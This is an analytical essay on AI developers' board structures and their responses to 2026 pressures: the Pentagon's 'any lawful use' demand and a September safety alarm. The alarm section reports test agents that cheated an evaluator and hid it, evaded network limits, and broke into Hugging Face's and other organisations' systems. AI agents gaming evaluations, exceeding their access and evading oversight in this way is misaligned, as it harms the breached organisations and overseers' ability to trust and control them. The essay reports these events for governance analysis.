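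New York will start collecting ownership information from large frontier developers in January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the previous five years, and file again after any material change. A publicly traded developer has to list only holders of 50% or more. If the state counts ownership rather than votes, Mark Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta will not appear, although he can replace its whole board. The state will publish the names of developers that have filed, but the law does not say it will publish their lists of owners. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office will have the power to make further rules. A rule requiring developers to report who can appoint and remove their directors would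 give observers the measure of board insulation they need, in the same form for every company.

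## Two cases in which several developers faced the same pressure

Most of these audits and filings will not arrive before 2027. For now, the best comparison comes from a shared shock, an event in which several developers face the same demand at about the same time. The developers all face the same news and politics, and there is no need to judge whether a petition at one company was as strong as a lawsuit at another.

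In the regression, subtracting one company's response from another's removes the period effect. If the demand was equally strong at both, it also removes the *b* × pressure term. The remaining gap combines the board's effect with every other lasting difference between the companies. Brackwater's expected response to the strong demand was 0.45 and Tarnfield's was 0.60, a gap of −0.15. Insulation contributed −0.30 and Brackwater's greater general readiness to give way contributed +0.15, so an estimate based on this demand alone would be half the board's true effect. The gap under the weak demand was +0.05, so it fell by 0.20 over the two steps of pressure between the demands, which gives the correct *d* of −0.10.

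An observer needs at least two shared shocks that differ in strength but involve the same kind of demand. AI developers faced two large ones in 2026, but the first was a demand for fewer limits on AI and the second was a demand for more caution.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude or shut down a model it had delivered.

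In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to all suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations but kept those two.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, or the Department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

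Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in surveillance. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei also noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

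The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a government contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million, but the company estimated that the full ban would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

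The full ban lasted less than a month. A federal judge in California suspended it on 26 March and ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, voted 2–1 to let the Department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion that month, so it evidently survived the dispute, but because of the injunction we can't know how much the refusal would otherwise have harmed it.

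The appeals ruling makes resistance riskier for every supplier, because a developer can now lose defence work for building its own limits into a model. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

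### What the other suppliers accepted

On 27 February, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department the same day.

The clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Anthropic had wanted limits that went beyond the law. For example, under a contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance, the Department could still use AI to search records it had legally bought.

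OpenAI also relied on technical controls that Anthropic had lacked. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as weapons. OpenAI would operate its own filters, and staff with security clearances would help oversee the work. If these controls work, they could enforce a limit better than a contract can. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws as they stand, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the "Department policy" it refers to.

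On 26 February, before the deal existed, employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the two uses. It eventually gathered nearly 900 names. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement, Fortune (2026) reported. Customers protested too. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to Fortune's report of 2 March, and Computing's *OpenAI scrambles to limit damage from US military deal* reports a 295% jump in people removing the ChatGPT app. That percentage is a poor measure of how many customers OpenAI lost, because few people remove an app on an ordinary day.

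Critics focused on the wording. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an OpenAI employee could not identify the clause that banned bulk analysis of purchased data. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its limits would hold.

On 2 March, four days after the staff letter, OpenAI and the Department added a ban on domestic surveillance that explicitly covered purchased personal data. The Department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the Department could still argue that some collection was incidental. Altman admitted that the company should not have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

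Google signed in late April. Its agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information carried by Hiru News. On 1 May the Department announced classified agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticized the Department for releasing no meaningful information about limits in the contracts.

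The response score here measures compliance, so a high score for the Department's demand means fewer limits on AI.

| Company | What it agreed | Score, Department's demand for "any lawful use" | Score, staff demand to refuse the two uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Offered to drop most limits, but kept two and lost the business | 0 | Already refused them |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with technical controls and a later ban on domestic surveillance | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 |
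| Google | Any lawful government purpose, by press report | 1 | 0 |
| SpaceX | Lawful operational use | 1 | Not scored |
| Microsoft | Lawful operational use | 1 | Not scored |
| Meta | Not on the Department's list | Not scored | Not scored |

A scorer who treated the whole negotiation as one request might give Anthropic 0.25 for the restrictions it offered to drop. Google's score of 0 could rise if its unpublished contract excludes the two uses.

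The staff letter allows the cleanest comparison in the table, because employees of two companies signed the same text. OpenAI changed its contract within days, while Google went on to sign broader terms. Both boards are insulated from ordinary investors, so this cannot explain the difference. OpenAI also had angry customers at the time, whereas Google signed two months later, after most of the attention had passed. The published total of signatures does not separate the two workforces, so staff pressure may have been much stronger at one company.

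### Conviction or corporate form

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA uses the dispute to test whether governance structures work. The abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, which LexBlog reprints, describes OpenAI's safeguards as the most elaborate among leading AI developers and Anthropic's as thinner. Yet Anthropic resisted the government, while OpenAI did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders rather than to corporate form.

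Goldblatt first attributes the safeguards' failure to the public benefit corporation, a form Delaware designed to protect an ordinary business's directors when they give up some profit for a social purpose. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, so the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission. Delaware also lets a company exempt its directors from damages for careless decisions, including those a mission-driven company most needs to police. Goldblatt also argues that no board structure can withstand a government determined to compel a company, or steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal vote.

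OpenAI's safeguards might have applied here. Its Safety and Security Committee has power over actions "relating to safety and security" (quoted in Fried and Reiter), which seems broad enough to cover a classified military contract. OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor its board in its long public explanation of the agreement. Amodei did not mention Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust when he refused the Department.

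It is hard to test whether conviction caused the resistance, because an observer may infer the conviction from the resistance itself. Some evidence about Amodei predates the ultimatum. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" against surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two limits had been in Anthropic's terms from the start. Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests a willingness to lose money on principle, though the figure is the company's own.

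But Altman professed the same red lines. If he believed cloud controls would protect them, he and Amodei disagreed about methods, not about how much the limits mattered. The Department also treated the companies differently. It accepted OpenAI's conditions quickly, and its negotiator told Amodei "we are very close here" on 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a risk. The California judge concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, not its position in the negotiations. On that reading, the outcomes differed partly because the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

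Corporate form may also have allowed Amodei to act on his convictions. Investors called Anthropic with concerns about the ban but could not easily replace its board. A hired chief executive with the same convictions might have lost the job if investors could replace the board. Anthropic's conduct fits the evidence from takeover protection, in which managers protected from investors followed their own preferences. The same freedom also explains why OpenAI, whose board is at least as well insulated, could make the opposite choice.

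Comparing all five developers that faced the demand reveals little about whether board structure affected their responses. Only Anthropic refused. Ordinary investors can replace Microsoft's board but not the other four, so if board structure had no effect and one company refused at random, there would still be an 80% chance that it was one of the four insulated companies. OpenAI had more safeguards on paper and still signed, which shows that such safeguards are not enough to make a company resist.

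### The alarm of September 2026

The second case began between May and July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four instances in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

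The period covered by the response score starts with a demand, and an accident is not one. Here it began in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly called for a pause in development. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Several costly steps came earlier, so they cannot count as responses to Coxon.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. According to Fortune's report on the pause, outside experts put the computing cost of investigating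 the break-in at $4 million to $15 million.

Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic said in mid-August its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that by 2 September the company had disclosed a temporary pause of some advanced training.

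Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. Altman agreed. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). That week OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised security concerns, and that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

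The scores below concern one request, to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models.

| Company | Promise or statement | Dated action | Later conduct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | To slow down when necessary, and to give outside evaluators employee-level access | Paused its most advanced training in late September and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on the 28th | Dismissed three safety researchers, and ran a pilot with outside evaluators | 0.5 |
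| Anthropic | To slow down, with the same access for evaluators | Signed the White House Accord on 29 September | Postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | 0.5 |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, called the direction right | Signed the Accord | Must hire an auditor by 31 December | 0.25 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Signed the Accord | Must hire an auditor by 31 December | 0.25 |
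| Meta | None on the pace of development | Signed the Accord | Must hire an auditor by 31 December | 0 |
| Microsoft | None on the pace of development | Published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September | Opened the draft to six weeks of public comment | 0 |

The Accord earns no points because it concerns auditing and internal controls, not the pace of development. Microsoft's draft code would forbid models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning from auditors. These rules are useful, but they would not slow development. A generous scorer who counted any new safety commitment would give Google, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft 0.25 each.

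OpenAI and Anthropic score only 0.5 because their pauses were temporary and covered only part of their work. By 18 November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had newer models on the market, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The evaluators' access is also hard to score. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation organisation Transluce told the AP that nobody was yet sure what "embedded" evaluators could investigate, or whether they could stay independent. All these scores are provisional until the one-year check in September 2027.

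### Who made the decisions

The public record of these decisions is almost entirely statements by executives. Altman announced that OpenAI would slow down, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the Astra delay. Amodei made Anthropic's commitments, and Musk and Hassabis spoke for their companies. No board or committee at the six developers is on record as ordering a pause or delay in August or September.

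OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have acted without telling anyone, as it may have done with the two delays that Zico Kolter described in court. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee between OpenAI's two pauses, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said he trusted the other members but mentioned none of their decisions. He also urged people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior". Outsiders can see that a model has not been released, but cannot check which training runs OpenAI stopped or who stopped them.

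If executives made all these decisions alone, the episode shows little about boards except that they did not prevent the pauses. A chief executive who orders a pause can end it at any time, unless a board or committee controls the restart. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but did not say who would make that judgment.

OpenAI also faces government pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the September pause, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued. The lawsuit should have its own row in the record of episodes, with OpenAI's later conduct scored against whatever safeguards California demands.

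### Did the alarm serve the companies?

Some observers think the warnings were good for the companies' business. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues that the largest developers were courting investors before going public and using safety to protect themselves from smaller rivals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist, such as military use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advised Coxon before his resignation, fears that the companies were weakening public demand for action.

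The remedies the companies sought give this view some support. They wanted to choose their own evaluators and help set the terms. Stosz, who used to run the federal agency that tests AI models, pointed out that they were not asking for more oversight from that agency. Anthropic listed its shares about two months after Amodei's essay.

Other facts fit this suspicion less well. OpenAI's first pause came before the public alarm, and Altman gave safety as his reason for not listing in 2026. Delaying a model would not usually impress investors, though a company can also advertise its power by calling its products dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years. The suspicion would be stronger if the promised slowdowns ended soon after the listing and the midterm elections with no new safeguards in place.

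A developer's motives don't affect the score, but they help predict its behavior, because a developer that slowed down to please investors will speed up again when investors lose patience.

### Reading the ranking

In September, the five developers with insulated boards averaged 0.30 and Microsoft scored 0. This is only weak evidence against the claim that insulation makes companies respond less, because Meta also scored 0. Picking one of the six companies at random would therefore produce a gap at least as large two times in six, a p-value of 33%. With the generous scores, Microsoft ties with three others and the p-value is 67%.

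Companies with hired chief executives also appear to respond less. Alphabet and Microsoft averaged 0.125, against about 0.31 for the other four. Five of the 15 possible pairs of companies average that low or lower, so the p-value is again 33%.

Unequal pressure explains the ranking more simply than boards or managers do. The alarm was mostly about the companies that scored highest. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Anthropic had found similar incidents of its own, and Coxon had worked at both developers.

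OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare with each other, because both faced strong pressure in both cases. OpenAI gave way at least in part to the Department in February, to its staff and customers in March, and to calls for caution in September. Anthropic refused the Department and partly met the calls for caution. On this small record, OpenAI responds to pressure in either direction, while Anthropic responds mainly when the demand matches what its leaders already believe. Both patterns occurred under boards that ordinary investors cannot replace.

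An observer could compare developers more fairly by creating a shared demand instead of waiting for one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions that anyone could put to every developer in identical words: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure. It must also identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or the developer must admit that nobody has. If a large pension fund sent the questions to all six developers on the same day, the observer could score their replies after 90 days.
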